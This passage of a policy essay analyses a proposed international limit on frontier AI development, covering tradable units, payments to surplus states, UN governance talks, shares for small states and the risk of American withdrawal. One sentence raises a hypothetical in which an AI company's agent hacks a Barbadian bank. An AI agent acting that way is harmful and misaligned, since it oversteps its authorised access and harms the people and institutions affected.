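China already competes for these countries' support. Its Global AI Governance Initiative includes shared benefits as a principle and, as Dennis and colleagues note, promises help with infrastructure and access to AI products. In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. An American-led partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for similar purposes, a thousandth of what surplus states would collect each year in the example.

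The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions of campaign groups called for an approach to AI led by the Global South, which is more than most governments have asked for.

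At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres asked governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, including shared approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that could not afford to take part. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted governments to develop it within a year, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country some computing power. But the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, so it would not create a global limit for countries to divide.

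The envoy also said that capacity matters so much to these governments because low-income countries have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, and in New Delhi he gave a target of $3 billion. Selling the spare units would raise more than 30 times as much every year, but rich countries are much more likely to agree to the fund.

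### Small states, strict limits and American withdrawal

Equal per-person shares would give the smallest states very little. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, would receive roughly $5 million a year. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, thinks that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. Either right could be worth more to Barbados than its share. The more than 30 UN members with fewer than a million people each would together hold less than 0.1 units, although each has the same vote in the General Assembly as India.

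A minimum of 0.02 units for every state would raise Barbados's income to about $59 million. It would help about 60 states and take about 0.8 units in total from the others, but each Barbadian's share would then be worth nearly twelve times each Indian's. Negotiators could avoid this inequality by keeping per-person shares equal and offering small states money, inspectors or legal rights instead.

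Many governments will also compare the rent with the growth they might lose. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that, under the right conditions, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over the next decade. For an economy of around $2 trillion, that would be $80 billion a year by the end of the decade, about three times the $26 billion that all African states would collect in rent. A limit on frontier development would not necessarily prevent this growth, since clinics and schools could keep using existing models. African governments would probably want guaranteed access to those models as well as shares.

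Surplus states would have a financial reason to keep the limit strict enough to make units scarce, and to report cheating that reduced demand for them. But they could also profit from loosening a very strict limit, as some countries in Helm's model of carbon trading gain by issuing extra permits. A treaty could require a larger majority to raise the limit than to lower it. This rule would not help if negotiators set the first limit too high in order to please both buyers and sellers.

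Paying surplus states could also make American support harder to win. China would collect about $10 billion of the $100 billion, so American politicians could attack the scheme as a subsidy to their country's main rival. Excluding China from the payments might satisfy them but would give China a reason to stay out of the scheme.

The greatest danger is that the United States might sign and later leave. It is the only deficit state at the end of the phase-in, so its departure would eliminate all the revenue. President Trump dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax" in September 2026, and a future president could hold the same view. Surplus states could threaten to stop enforcing the limit if the payments stopped, but this would also endanger their own people. They could instead ask for several years' rent in advance, or agree beforehand to close their markets to developers from any state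 that left. At the Barbados summit, President Macron proposed making market access conditional on accepting the safety principles in a declaration he had sponsored. India could credibly threaten to close its market because it has so many potential customers, but Malawi would need other countries to join it.
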